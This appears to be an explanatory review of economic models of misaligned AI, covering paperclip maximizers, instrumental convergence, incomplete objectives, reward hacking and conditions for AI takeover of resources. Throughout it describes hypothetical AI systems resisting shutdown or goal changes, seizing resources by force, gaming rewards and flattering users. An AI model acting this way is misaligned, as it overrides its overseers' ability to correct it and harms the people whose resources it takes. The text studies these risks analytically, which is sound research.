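# Economic Models of Misaligned AI and Resource Acquisition

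## What economists mean by a misaligned optimizer

Economic models of misaligned AI describe mathematically what happens when an AI system pursues an aim that its owners or society do not share, and could use resources that people want for other purposes. Thompson (2026) notes in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that economists have written little about existential risk from AI, and that most of this work weighs the risk against economic growth.

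The usual starting point is a thought experiment from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Bostrom imagined a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, whose top goal is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible. Its programmers meant well but made a mistake in designing its goals. The machine turns the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. It also resists any attempt to change its goal, because a machine with a different goal would make fewer paperclips.

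This story bothered Joshua Gans as an economist. In a blog post, *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* (2017), he wrote that it should be possible to express an argument of this kind in a proper economic or game-theoretic model. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017), his attempt at one, keeps only an objective (paperclips), a resource constraint (the world's resources are fixed) and rival claimants (the people who already hold those resources).

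Let *x* be the resources the AI controls, *X* the total that exists, and π(*x*) the payoff the AI gets from using *x*. The AI chooses *x* to maximize π(*x*), up to the limit *X*, and people live on the remainder, *X* − *x*. Gans ranks everyone, including the AI, by strength and lets the stronger party take everything from the weaker. If the AI outranks every person and π is still rising when *x* reaches *X*, the AI ends up with everything. Gans calls the proof trivial and omits it, which means the outcome of the paperclip story depends almost entirely on those two conditions. If π instead levels off early, for example because the AI can make paperclips only from certain metals, the AI has no use for the other resources and people keep them.

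### The vocabulary

An agent's objective is the quantity it acts to maximize, such as the day's takings for a taxi driver who lives on fares. Economists usually write it as a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number, higher for preferred outcomes. An agent can have an objective in this sense without having feelings or consciousness. A misaligned optimizer is an AI that effectively pursues an objective different from that of the people it affects.

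That definition covers very different degrees of conflict. In Thompson's model, a misaligned AI puts zero weight on human welfare. It is indifferent to people rather than hostile, and harms them when it gains from doing so. Gans requires only that the AI and the person who switches it on have different interests. The conflict is milder still in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter 2026), where the AI works for a firm and its objective is the sum of the firm's expected profit and a score from a task that nobody authorized. A result about Pinter's AI does not automatically apply to Thompson's, which has no stake in its owner's profit.

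Whether an AI is misaligned also depends on whose objective it is measured against. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what downsides. For example, an AI that raises a factory's profits by polluting a river is aligned with the factory's owner but not with the people downstream.

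Economists had a theory of delegation long before AI. In this theory, a principal delegates a task to an agent, as a homeowner does to a builder, who might prefer to put cheap pipes behind the wall. Principals can rarely observe or specify everything they care about, so they often rely on a proxy, a measure that stands in for what they want but can rise while the real aim suffers. A school that drills its pupils for the exam, for example, can raise its results while teaching them less. Emory University's *When AI Follows the Rules but Misses the Point* describes an AI system that researchers asked to design a railway network with the lowest risk of collisions, and which halted all the trains. Unlike the textbook builder, the system did not act out of greed or laziness.

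Gans doubts that the standard remedies from this theory, such as better contracts, can remove large risks from a superintelligent agent. Thompson adds that contracts need somebody strong enough to enforce them. If nobody is, the agent can turn to appropriation, which means getting resources by force or theft instead of by voluntary exchange. Thompson's paperclip AI needs zinc that people own, and it can either pay the market price or steal it.

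That choice can depend on patience. The discount factor, usually written δ, is the weight, between 0 and 1, that an agent puts on next period's payoff relative to today's. A saver with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 is indifferent between $90 now and $100 in a year. A payment of $1 every year, starting now and never ending, is worth $1/(1 − δ), or $10 to that saver and $2 to someone whose factor is 0.5. So a patient thief, whose discount factor is high, loses more than an impatient one by ruining victims who would otherwise produce something worth taking next year.

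The remaining two terms are for settings with many agents. A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices and choices at which every market clears and nobody can influence a price alone. For example, a farmer who brings one extra sack of wheat to a large market sells it at the going price. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision that caused it, such as the noise neighbors hear from a late party. Thompson treats pollution from a paperclip factory as closely related to theft, because it lowers the value of what people own and they aren't paid for the loss. Pinter's model includes both concepts. Each firm and each AI takes prices as given, and each AI's misuse of computing power slightly raises the chance of a loss that hits every firm.

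### Why the choice of goal may not matter much

Nobody plans to build a paperclip maximizer, but the instrumental convergence thesis implies that AIs with other goals could cause the same trouble. It holds that very different final goals make the same subgoals useful, such as gaining resources.

In a March 2008 lecture, whose transcript he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued from a deliberately harmless example, a robot built to play chess. If someone switches the robot off, it can't play any more chess, so its objective gives it a reason to prevent that. Space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, including chess, and a chess objective gives no weight to the people who lose out when the robot acquires these resources. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds more concrete examples of useful resources, namely computing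 power and money for chess books and tutors.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated the thesis more carefully. Some intermediate goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He avoided Omohundro's word "drive", which suggests a psychological urge. He pointed out that people file tax returns for many different ultimate reasons, but one would not normally say they have a drive to do it. He also proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The philosopher Gallow summarizes the combination by saying that Bostrom urges humility about a superintelligence's ends but not about its means.

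Resources are an input to nearly every objective, so one can predict that a stranger will accept $100 without knowing what the stranger will buy. Even a modest goal may not limit an AI's use of resources enough to leave the rest for people. Bostrom considers an AI that must make exactly 32 paperclips and observes that it could keep using resources to recheck its count. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the AI will continue if it gives up nothing it values by doing so.

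Bostrom lists several limits to the thesis. An agent without efficient technology for gathering resources may find the effort not worthwhile. An agent facing rivals of similar power has to take them into account, in ways that Bostrom says nobody yet fully understands. Resources can also be worth having without being worth stealing, and much of the economics concerns this distinction. Thompson suggests that economizing, or achieving an end with the fewest resources, may itself be a convergent subgoal. If the threat of punishment makes trade the most economical way to get zinc, even an AI that gives people no weight will buy its zinc. This is compatible with Bostrom's view. He worries that good conduct that depends on circumstances ends when they change, so an AI that cooperates because cooperation yields the most paperclips will stop once destroying people yields more.

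### What the models try to answer

Some models describe what a misaligned AI would do. Gans and Thompson both fix the AI's objective and its strength relative to people, then calculate its best choice. In their models, the AI is the decision-maker and people are mostly part of its environment, though in some of Thompson's games they can punish the AI or flee.

Whether markets would select or restrain such AIs is a separate question, because it depends on the combined behavior of many firms and AIs. Pinter distinguishes two approaches. In recent work by Ely and Szentes and by Chassang, selection acts on the objectives, so that AIs with some objectives spread and others die out. Pinter instead holds the AI's objective fixed and asks whether market prices make misbehavior more or less attractive.

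A third group of papers examines how much risk of takeover a society should accept in return for the benefits of AI. Takeover here means a lasting transfer of control over society's resources from people to AI. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighs faster growth from AI against existential risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) studies how much extinction risk a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker acting for everyone, would tolerate. Extinction is narrower than takeover, since people could lose control and survive. These papers model society's choice of how much risk to accept, and often don't model the AI as a decision-maker.

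It is easy to take an answer from the wrong group. A planner's refusal to accept even a small chance of extinction reflects the planner's preferences and is not evidence about whether an AI would seize anything. Similarly, a government can't use a proof that some AI would rather trade than steal to decide what chance of being wrong it should accept.

### Harm that a model derives and harm that it assumes

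In his model, Gans specifies an objective, a stock of resources and a ranking by strength, then derives people's loss from the AI's choice rather than assuming a probability of disaster. If the objective is changed so that π levels off, the loss shrinks. Thompson's simplest game also derives harm from the AI's choice. The AI steals if punishing the theft would leave people worse off than tolerating it, and trades otherwise.

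Compare one version of the risk in *The Economics of p(doom)*. Its central ingredient is a hazard rate, the probability per year that a catastrophe happens given that it has not happened yet. Write *C* for consumption, *M* for the highest level the hazard can approach, and ζ for how quickly it gets there. The hazard rate is then

*M* × (1 − e^(−ζ(*C* − 1))).

The hazard is zero at *C* = 1. With ζ set to 1 for illustration, it reaches about 63 percent of *M* when consumption is 2 and about 95 percent when consumption is 4. The model assumes that the hazard rises with consumption, instead of deriving this from an AI's choice between theft and trade. It then derives how the planner responds.

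Thompson complains that work on growth and risk assumes a misaligned superintelligence will harm people. That description seems right, but the criticism is only partly fair, since someone deciding whether to accept a gamble needs the odds and does not always need the mechanism behind them. Still, a model that assumes harm cannot be evidence that the harm is likely, and it can assess a safety policy only if its author has already specified how that policy changes the odds. The hazard formula has no term for proposals such as punishing AIs for theft or giving them property of their own.

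Pinter's model uses the AI's objective and market prices to derive how much computing power the AI diverts from its owner's work. It assumes, as Pinter states openly, that this diversion raises the probability of a loss to the whole economy. The model can therefore explain why diversion might be high or low, but any justification for linking diversion to such a loss has to come from outside the model.

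Models that derive harm also rest on assumptions, but these come earlier in the argument. In his basic version, Gans assumes that the AI is already stronger than everyone, that using power consumes no resources, and that weaker parties cannot form coalitions. If the AI's seizure of all resources seems implausible, any mistake will be in these assumptions rather than in the algebra.

A theorem shows that a conclusion follows from stated premises, but it cannot show that those premises hold. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) proved a version of the claim about resource acquisition, and they wrote that their results support Omohundro and Bostrom "at least insofar as these simple models apply to reality". Their agent always finds the best available plan, while real systems have to use approximations. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that their theorems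 may have little bearing on which plans a particular limited system would find.

A theorem can also show which premise a disagreement depends on. Gans adds the premise that an AI can improve itself only by employing separate AIs with goals of their own. Under this premise, a paperclip AI that activated a specialist in gaining power would lose its own resources to a stronger agent with different aims. It therefore leaves the specialist switched off, and the seizure never happens. If an AI can instead grow more powerful while keeping its original goal, the model again predicts the seizure. Gans writes that whether an AI can bind its future self in this way is "not a question this paper can answer", and he leaves it to AI researchers and philosophers.

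## Objectives that leave out part of what people value

Gans's paperclip AI gives no weight to anything people want. A real designer would include at least some of what people want in an AI's objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, found conditions under which an AI pursuing such an incomplete objective eventually does unlimited damage. They compare the designer to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, forgot about food, and starved.

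In the model, people value *L* features of the world, and their utility rises whenever any feature increases. The AI's objective is a proxy that includes only *J* of these features, where *J* is smaller than *L*. A resource constraint links all the features, so once the resources are fully in use, more of one feature means less of another. Each feature also has a floor, the lowest level it can reach. The AI keeps changing the world to raise the proxy as high as possible.

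If this process settles, every feature the objective omits ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the AI could score higher by lowering it slightly and putting the freed resources into a feature the objective includes, so the process would not yet have settled. This need not be a disaster, because the floor might be comfortable, or people might gain more from the included features than they lose from the omitted ones.

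The main theorem gives two conditions that together guarantee a disaster. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than whatever standard people choose. (Formally, for every utility level *u*, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and give a utility of at least *u* form a compact set, which here means closed and bounded.) Second, at least one feature left out of the objective must have a low enough minimum value. For any level of utility, if that minimum is low enough, the AI ends up pushing utility down to that level or below. This holds whichever *J* features the designer chose and however the AI searches for improvements.

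The first condition can fail. If people treat two goods as perfect substitutes, their utility is *x* + *y*. When that total cannot exceed 10, an AI that turns all the *y* into *x* leaves them as well off as before. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, given some technical assumptions, the condition holds when returns diminish enough that the utility from putting another unit of resources into a feature falls toward zero as the feature grows.

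### A worked example

A town has ten units of water a day. A factory uses *x* of them and households use *y*. The townspeople want the factory's goods as well as drinking water, and their utility is log *x* + log *y*, using natural logarithms. An AI manages the supply, and its objective is to maximize *x*.

The table shows people's utility as the AI diverts water to the factory, and what it would be if the utility function were √*x* + √*y* instead. Beside each utility, it gives the total supply that would produce the same utility if split evenly between the factory and the households.

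| Factory, households | log *x* + log *y* | Equivalent shared supply | √*x* + √*y* | Equivalent shared supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 3.22 | 10 | 4.47 | 10 |
| 9, 1 | 2.20 | 6 | 4.00 | 8 |
| 9.9, 0.1 | −0.01 | 2.0 | 3.46 | 6.0 |
| 9.99, 0.01 | −2.30 | 0.6 | 3.26 | 5.3 |
| 10, 0 | minus infinity | 0 | 3.16 | 5 |

With logarithmic utility, each further tenfold cut in household water eventually lowers people's utility by about 2.30 units, and the cuts can continue without limit. The AI gains very little from the later cuts. Going from 9.9 to 9.99 raises its score by less than 1 percent, but it still makes the cut because its objective gives no weight to people's loss.

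With square roots, utility falls no lower than 3.16. Even with no household water, people are as well off as they would be with five units split evenly between the two uses. In the theorem's terms, the two cases differ because, when each feature is measured by the utility it gives people, log *y* has no lower bound, while √*y* can't fall below zero.

So unlimited loss depends on the shape of utility near zero and on how close to zero the AI can push a feature. If the pipes always delivered at least 0.1 units to households, log utility would never fall below −0.01. The logarithm seems to fit water better, since people die without it, and the square root may fit most conveniences better. But the theorem requires only one unmentioned feature that behaves like water.

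Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends online content. Utility is the sum of four features: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four can't add up to more than 100, and the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a utility of 16. If the AI raises revenue and engagement together, utility first climbs to 20, with all four features at 5. It then falls to about 14.1, with diversity and well-being at zero. A company that saw only the rise would conclude that the proxy worked. The example shows utility rising and then falling, but it doesn't show an unlimited loss, because the constraint keeps utility from going below −20.

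### Objectives that mention everything

One could try to avoid the theorem by listing every feature people value. Neth (2026) pointed out that an objective can be simpler than human values without omitting anything. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They considered AIs whose objectives rise with all of these features but trade them off at the wrong rates.

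A state is efficient if no feature can rise without another falling. Cross and colleagues prove that, when the range of possible states is bounded, some objective of this kind drives utility down to a given level if and only if some efficient state has utility that low. In their example, a restaurant's AI values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and some such AI would give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

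If the town's AI maximizes log *x* + *w* log *y*, where *w* is the weight on household water, it leaves households with 10*w*/(1 + *w*) units. The correct weight is 1, which gives the highest possible utility, 3.22. With *w* at one half, households get 3.3 units and utility is only slightly lower, at 3.10. With *w* at one ninth, they get 1 unit and utility is 2.20. With *w* at one thousandth, they get about 0.01 units and utility is −2.30. Leaving household water out is the limit as *w* approaches zero, and moderate mistakes in the weights are far less dangerous than omission. Cross and colleagues concede that they show only that disastrous objectives exist, not how likely training is to produce one.

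### Limiting the AI's impact and updating its objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze two remedies. The first is to make the AI hold every unmentioned feature at its starting level. If the proxy matches how people value the mentioned features, any rise in the proxy then also raises utility. Suppose the factory starts with 2 units of water, households have 5, and 3 go unused. The AI gives the unused water to the factory, and utility rises from 2.30 to 3.22. If households instead start with 8 units, no water is unused and the AI can do nothing, even though moving 3 units from households to the factory would help people. The rule is also difficult to implement because the AI has to leave unchanged many features that nobody has listed.

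The second remedy is to review the AI's work at regular intervals and either give it a new proxy or switch it off. In the worst case, the AI could wreck an unmentioned feature for a tiny gain before the first review, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the AI is efficient, taking from unmentioned features only what it uses to improve the mentioned ones. The designer can then name whichever features currently give people the most utility per unit of resources, and small steps will leave people better off. If the factory has 2 units and households have 8, the designer tells the AI to raise *x* and stops it at 5.

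This guarantee holds only if the AI changes the world slowly compared with the time between reviews and does not interfere with the reviews. The second condition is a strong assumption, because an AI that maximizes *x* has the same reason to resist being stopped at 5 as Omohundro's chess robot has to resist being switched off.

Updating can also stall before it reaches the best outcome. Suppose three uses of water, each with logarithmic utility, have 2, 2 and 8 units, and the proxy can include only one of them. If the designer includes the first use, the AI might take water from the second, which has just as little. Combining the remedies solves this if the proxy can include two uses. In each round, the designer includes the uses with the least and the most water and holds the third fixed. The split goes from 2, 2, 8 to 5, 2, 5, then to 3.5, 3.5, 5, and so on toward 4, 4, 4. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell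 prove that this procedure converges to the best outcome, but it requires the assumptions behind both remedies.

Another option is to limit what the AI can do. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study fixed objectives that score outcomes rather than actions. The true reward in their model always lies between −1 and 1, which limits how large a loss can be, so they define catastrophe by a threshold between two baselines. The first is the value people get from an AI that acts without any knowledge. The second, usually much lower, is the value they get from an AI that expertly pursues an objective unrelated to theirs. For example, an untrained robot falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent robot with a random objective might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable.

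Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable AI falls below the threshold unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what people want. Limiting its capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces something valuable, but that amount is hard to know in advance. In the town, starting from 2 and 8, an AI that can move only 3 units of water produces the best outcome, and one that can move 7.99 units produces −2.30. Doubts about the result are best directed at the gap between the baselines, because the argument requires expert pursuit of the wrong objective to be much worse than incompetence.

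How much optimization is too much also depends on the errors in the proxy. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), strong optimization stays useful when extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors. As extreme errors become relatively more common, further optimization becomes useless and then harmful. Developers of language models already limit optimization by penalizing a model for straying from its original behavior. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* that capping the reward under such a penalty limits how far the model can stray.

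### Why rewards are incomplete, as contracts are

Economists and lawyers faced the problem of incomplete specifications long before AI designers did. A complete contract would specify an agent's reward for every action in every circumstance, but people almost never write one. For example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 does not cover the case where a hurricane destroys the crop.

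In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue that AI rewards are incomplete for the same reasons contracts are. People who write contracts can't foresee everything, and neither can people who design rewards. When OpenAI rewarded an AI for points in a boat-racing game, for example, it didn't foresee that the AI would circle around targets that earned points instead of finishing the race. Thinking through and drafting extra terms is expensive, as is extra engineering. Just as courts can't enforce terms that nobody can verify, designers can't use rewards that current methods can't teach. People also sometimes leave gaps on purpose, planning to fill them once they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

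Yet most incomplete contracts between people don't end like Midas's wish. Economists and lawyers explain this differently, and AI designers can learn from both.

### Strong rewards for what is easy to measure

Economists observe that employers often keep rewards weak. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) argue that many jobs pay a fixed wage, even when good measures of performance exist, because a reward for one task draws effort away from the others. If schools pay teachers for test scores, teachers may spend less time on creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

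In one of their models, a homeowner hires a contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without some of these unmeasured qualities. On a fixed wage, the contractor is willing to work up to a certain number of hours and divides them as the homeowner prefers. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes the contractor spend all of those hours on finishing on time. The best contract therefore has no bonus. The result is this stark because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that, to the contractor, an hour on one task is a perfect substitute for an hour on the other.

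They also have a formula for less extreme cases. Let *B*₁ be the benefit of a little more effort on the measured task, *B*₂ the benefit of the same effort on the unmeasured one, and *d* the amount of unmeasured effort that each unit of measured effort displaces. Ignoring the agent's dislike of risk, the best reward rate is

*B*₁ − *dB*₂.

Suppose an extra hour of test preparation is worth $10 and an extra hour of creative teaching is worth $15. If each hour of test preparation displaces half an hour of creative teaching, the best reward for test preparation is $2.50 an hour. If it displaces 0.8 hours, the best reward is −$2 an hour, so the school should discourage test preparation even though it is useful.

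Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to self-driving cars. A designer can easily reward a car for arriving quickly, but not for cooperating with other drivers, so the designer may need to reward speed less than they could. However, a fixed wage works for teachers because they would teach some creative thinking without a bonus, while an AI that cares only about its reward has no reason to do anything useful if that reward never changes.

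*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) includes such a baseline in a model of AI training. The AI divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities of its work, and the evaluation measures only some of them. People put weight *v* on a quality, and its weight in the evaluation is *r*. The extent to which the AI follows the evaluation rather than what people want is λ, which is between 0 and 1. The AI's weight on a measured quality is λ*r* + (1 − λ)*v*, and on an unmeasured one it is only (1 − λ)*v*.

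In an example with two qualities, both with *v* = 1, the evaluation measures only one, and each improves with the square root of effort. People would like the AI to split its effort evenly. With λ = 0.5 and *r* = 1, it puts 80 percent into the measured quality, and if the designer triples *r*, the share rises to about 94 percent. Among measured qualities, the AI puts too much effort into those that the evaluation overweights. Wang and Huang explain flattery by chatbots this way. In their account, human raters struggle to tell a pleasing mistake from an unwelcome truth, so the evaluation puts too much weight on pleasing the user.

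They also argue that the problem must get worse as AIs use more tools, because tools can interact in pairs and each interaction may need its own check. Ten tools form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so evaluations will plausibly cover a shrinking share of what matters. But the distortion need not always grow as a result. In their formula, if the evaluation measures nothing, every weight shrinks by the same factor, and the AI divides its effort exactly as people would like. This is the fixed-wage case again, and the result holds only because the model assumes that the AI partly shares people's aims.

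### What human contracts borrow from law and custom

According to lawyers, a contract between people always includes more than its text. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the example of a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks the vase over, because breaking it doesn't reduce the reward. A person with the same contract would walk around it, because people face consequences that the robot's reward leaves out. Courts read unstated terms into contracts, so a worker who broke the vase might have to pay for the damage. The worker could also lose the job or a good reputation, and would probably feel guilty.

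Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that to fill the gap, an AI must be able to predict which actions a community would condemn in a particular situation and count that condemnation against them. They doubt that a fixed list of values would work. If the boxes contain medical equipment that patients urgently need, breaking the vase may be right, unless the patients consider the vase sacred.

Today's language models would probably predict correctly that most owners would object to a broken vase. It is harder to guarantee that an AI's objective takes such predictions into account, since an AI can know that households need water and still have an objective that leaves this out. Predicted condemnation is also only a proxy for harm, so an AI that minimizes it might avoid harm that people would notice but ignore or conceal other harm.

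### Aligned with the owner, harmful to others

So far, the town's AI has been misaligned because its objective omits something its principal wants. Suppose instead that the AI works for the factory's owner, who lives elsewhere and cares only about the factory. Its objective, *x*, now includes everything its principal wants, but the AI still takes all ten units of water and the households get none.

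Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call an AI directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it pursues society's goals, taking into account everyone it affects. They imagine a developer, Mark, whose recommendation system maximizes engagement on a social network and also increases political polarization. If the polarization dismays Mark, the system is not doing what he wants, and this is a direct alignment problem. If he finds out about it and carries on, the system is doing what he wants, and this is a social alignment problem.

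This distinction weakens the remedy of regular updates, which works only if the person who controls the AI cares about what the objective leaves out. The factory's owner could stop the AI at 5 units but has no reason to. LaCroix makes a related point about predictive policing, where the communities that a system affects most have the least ability to correct it.

Not every harm to others counts as social misalignment. A company whose AI improves its products may take customers from a rival, and societies generally allow this because consumers benefit. Korinek and Balwit want AI systems to weigh externalities as society would, which usually doesn't mean eliminating them.

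The theorem assumes a single utility function, but a society may not have one. Majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that no voting method except dictatorship can always avoid problems of this kind. Korinek and Balwit therefore define social alignment using only comparisons that people broadly agree on. These comparisons are enough to rule out leaving households with no water, but perhaps not to choose between 5 units and 6.

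Korinek and Balwit argue that societies should increasingly impose norms directly on AI systems, in addition to the existing norms for the people and companies that operate them, because operators may break the rules or fail to control their systems. They recommend taxes for externalities that society wants to reduce but not ban. If the factory's profit is log *x* and the town charges 0.2 per unit of water, the owner's net profit, log *x* − 0.2*x*, is highest at 5 units. An AI that serves the owner perfectly will then take 5 units and leave the other 5, as long as the town can measure what the factory takes and make the owner pay for it.

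## When an AI could seize every resource

The water tax works only if the town can make the factory's owner pay. If an AI were strong enough to ignore the town, whether it took resources would depend on what it gained by taking them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares modeled this choice for an AI that doesn't care what happens to the people it takes from.

The model divides the universe into regions. At each step the AI chooses an action for every region, and an action can use up resources, produce them, or both. The AI can spend resources from one region in any other. It scores the final state of each region and follows the plan with the highest total score. It is indifferent to a region if all of that region's possible states score the same, and people might live in such a region.

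Suppose the AI can extract more resources from this region than it uses to extract them, just as a solar panel can return more energy than was used to make it. Suppose also that these resources would let the AI reach a higher score elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan then extracts resources from the region. Even if the AI cares somewhat about the region, it still takes some resources when the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose by disturbing the region.

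They illustrate this with a universe made of bits. The AI wants as many 1s as possible in its own region. It can burn any bit, destroying it and releasing one unit of energy, and it can use one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose its region starts as four 0s and people live in another region of four bits. Without touching the people's bits, the AI can burn two of its own and flip the other two, which gives it two 1s. If it burns the people's bits instead, it can flip all four of its own. People would be no safer if the AI also wanted 1s in their region, because it would then burn nearly every bit there or set it to 1, whatever pattern they preferred.

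The key premise is that an AI gains more resources by taking them than it uses in the process. Plentiful energy in the asteroid belt would not by itself spare the Earth, since an AI can strip both. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it implausible that the Earth would not be worth the effort. A square meter of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it holds roughly 100 million more. These figures cover only the gain. The resources an AI would use depend on how well people can defend themselves or retaliate, and the model contains no people who make decisions, only a region that changes in response to the AI's actions. The AI would trade with people if that brought in more than force.

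The model also takes the AI's abilities as given. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that it is awkward for modeling an AI's efforts to increase its own intelligence. Gans models this missing step, in which the AI has to acquire the power to take resources.

### An economy run by strength

Gans's rule that the stronger take from the weaker comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (2007). They call an economy with this rule a jungle. A jungle equilibrium is an allocation in which no agent can gain by taking something from a weaker one. If three people compete for three houses, the strongest takes their favorite, the next strongest chooses from the other two, and the weakest gets what is left. Nobody needs to exchange anything, and what people end up with depends on their relative strength, whereas in a market it would depend on what they owned at the start.

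Piccione and Rubinstein prove that a jungle equilibrium always exists. Under standard assumptions it is also efficient, meaning nobody could be better off without someone else being worse off. But efficiency is a weak reason to favor an allocation. If a paperclip-maximizing AI held everything, that would be efficient too, because returning anything to people would leave the AI with fewer paperclips.

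They also limit how much each agent can consume because, they remark, the strongest agent would otherwise get everything and the equilibrium would be uninteresting. This is a reasonable way to model people's basic needs, but it excludes a paperclip maximizer, whose consumption has no such limit. Gans includes this case and uses Houba, Luttens and Weikard's (2014) extension of the jungle model, in *Pareto Efficiency in the Jungle*, to let a strong agent take from many weaker ones at once.

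### What technology and power cost

In Gans's model, the AI can do research that makes more kinds of resources usable for paperclips. If it spends θ units of resources on research, it can use *r*(θ) units in total, including the θ it has spent. It maximizes *r*(θ) − θ, so it keeps doing research until spending one more unit would make only one more unit usable, or until all resources are usable.

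Say the world has 100 units of resources. If *r*(θ) = 8√θ, the AI spends 16 units on research, which makes 32 usable, and turns the other 16 into paperclips. People keep 68. If research is more productive and *r*(θ) = 20√θ, the AI needs to spend only 25 units on research to make all 100 usable, and the remaining 75 become paperclips.

Gans treats power the same way. People's strength *s* runs from 0 to 1, and *f*(*s*) describes how much people at each strength hold. The AI can reach strength *y* at a cost of *c*(*y*), and it then takes everything that weaker people hold. Let *c*′(*s*) be the rate at which the cost rises at strength *s*. The AI ends up taking everything if

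*f*(*s*) > *c*′(*s*) for every *s*.

In words, each small increase in strength must bring in more resources than it uses. (Gans lists a second sufficient condition, but any case that meets it also meets this one.) If people at every strength hold the same share of the 100 units and *c*(*y*) = 30*y*², the condition holds, and the AI uses 30 units to gain power and has 70 left for paperclips. If *c*(*y*) = 100*y*², the AI stops gaining strength halfway up the ranking, and the stronger half of the population keeps its 50 units.

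The AI starts with nothing, so each step can use only resources it has already taken. It can therefore begin only if robbing the weakest person requires no resources. If that first step required 5 units, the AI couldn't begin, even if seizing everything would yield many times that amount. Gans notes that philosophers usually expect an AI to get past this stage by persuading people or trading with them.

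### Why the AI might hold back

These calculations treat power as something the AI can simply buy. Gans then argues that a superintelligent paperclip AI would choose not to, and his argument has four premises:

1. An AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with goals of their own.
2. To gain power, it needs an AI that specializes in accumulating power.
3. It can't control that specialist.
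4. It foresees this.

Gans defines a control problem as one that arises when a new AI has different interests from the agent that switches it on, is stronger than that agent, and wants more resources than that agent and everyone weaker hold between them. The power specialist meets all three conditions. It spends whatever it has on becoming more powerful, so even a rule requiring it to hand over spare resources would yield nothing. If the paperclip AI switched the specialist on, it would end up with no paperclips, whereas it can make some by leaving the specialist off. Gans explained in *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* that keeping an off-switch wouldn't help, because the specialist might see the switch as a threat.

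The paperclip AI can still employ research specialists, which have no power to seize anything. These specialists won't switch on a power specialist either, for the same reason. The paperclip AI then gets all its resources through voluntary trade, so Gans concludes that it can't make people worse off. That goes too far, since a factory that pays for all its zinc can still pollute a river. The argument also doesn't rule out harm from an AI that someone deliberately builds to seek power.

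### Gaining power without a separate AI

Gans bases the need for specialists on the division of labor, which Charles Babbage extended to mental work in 1832. But the division of labor supports only the claim that specialists are faster. If the AI could gain power alone at a cost of 45*y*² instead of 30*y*², each step would still bring in more than it cost, and the AI would still take everything. The AI holds back completely only if working alone is useless or prohibitively expensive.

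Gans also assumes that the AI has no power when people switch it on. That assumption looks weaker than it did in 2017. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) considers it undeniable, after a number of hacking incidents, that AI poses a significant cybersecurity risk. Developers train general-purpose models that can find security holes, so those models don't need to build a specialist hacking AI first. If developers made an AI stronger than everyone else, it would have nothing to delegate and would seize every resource, as in Gans's simplest model.

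Another route is better hardware. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, considers an AI that runs faster without changing its software. He thinks this puts the AI's goal at relatively little risk, though running much faster might still change its priorities. The AI might also have to build a semiconductor factory, which people would have a good chance of noticing.

The hardest case is an AI that rewrites itself, because the catastrophe returns if the AI keeps its original goal. But rewriting itself instead of building a separate AI doesn't guarantee that it will keep that goal. *Embedded Agency* argues that there is "no deep difference" between building a successor that shares your goals and keeping your own goals the same. Salib agrees that an AI that retrains itself faces much the same problem as one that trains a replacement.

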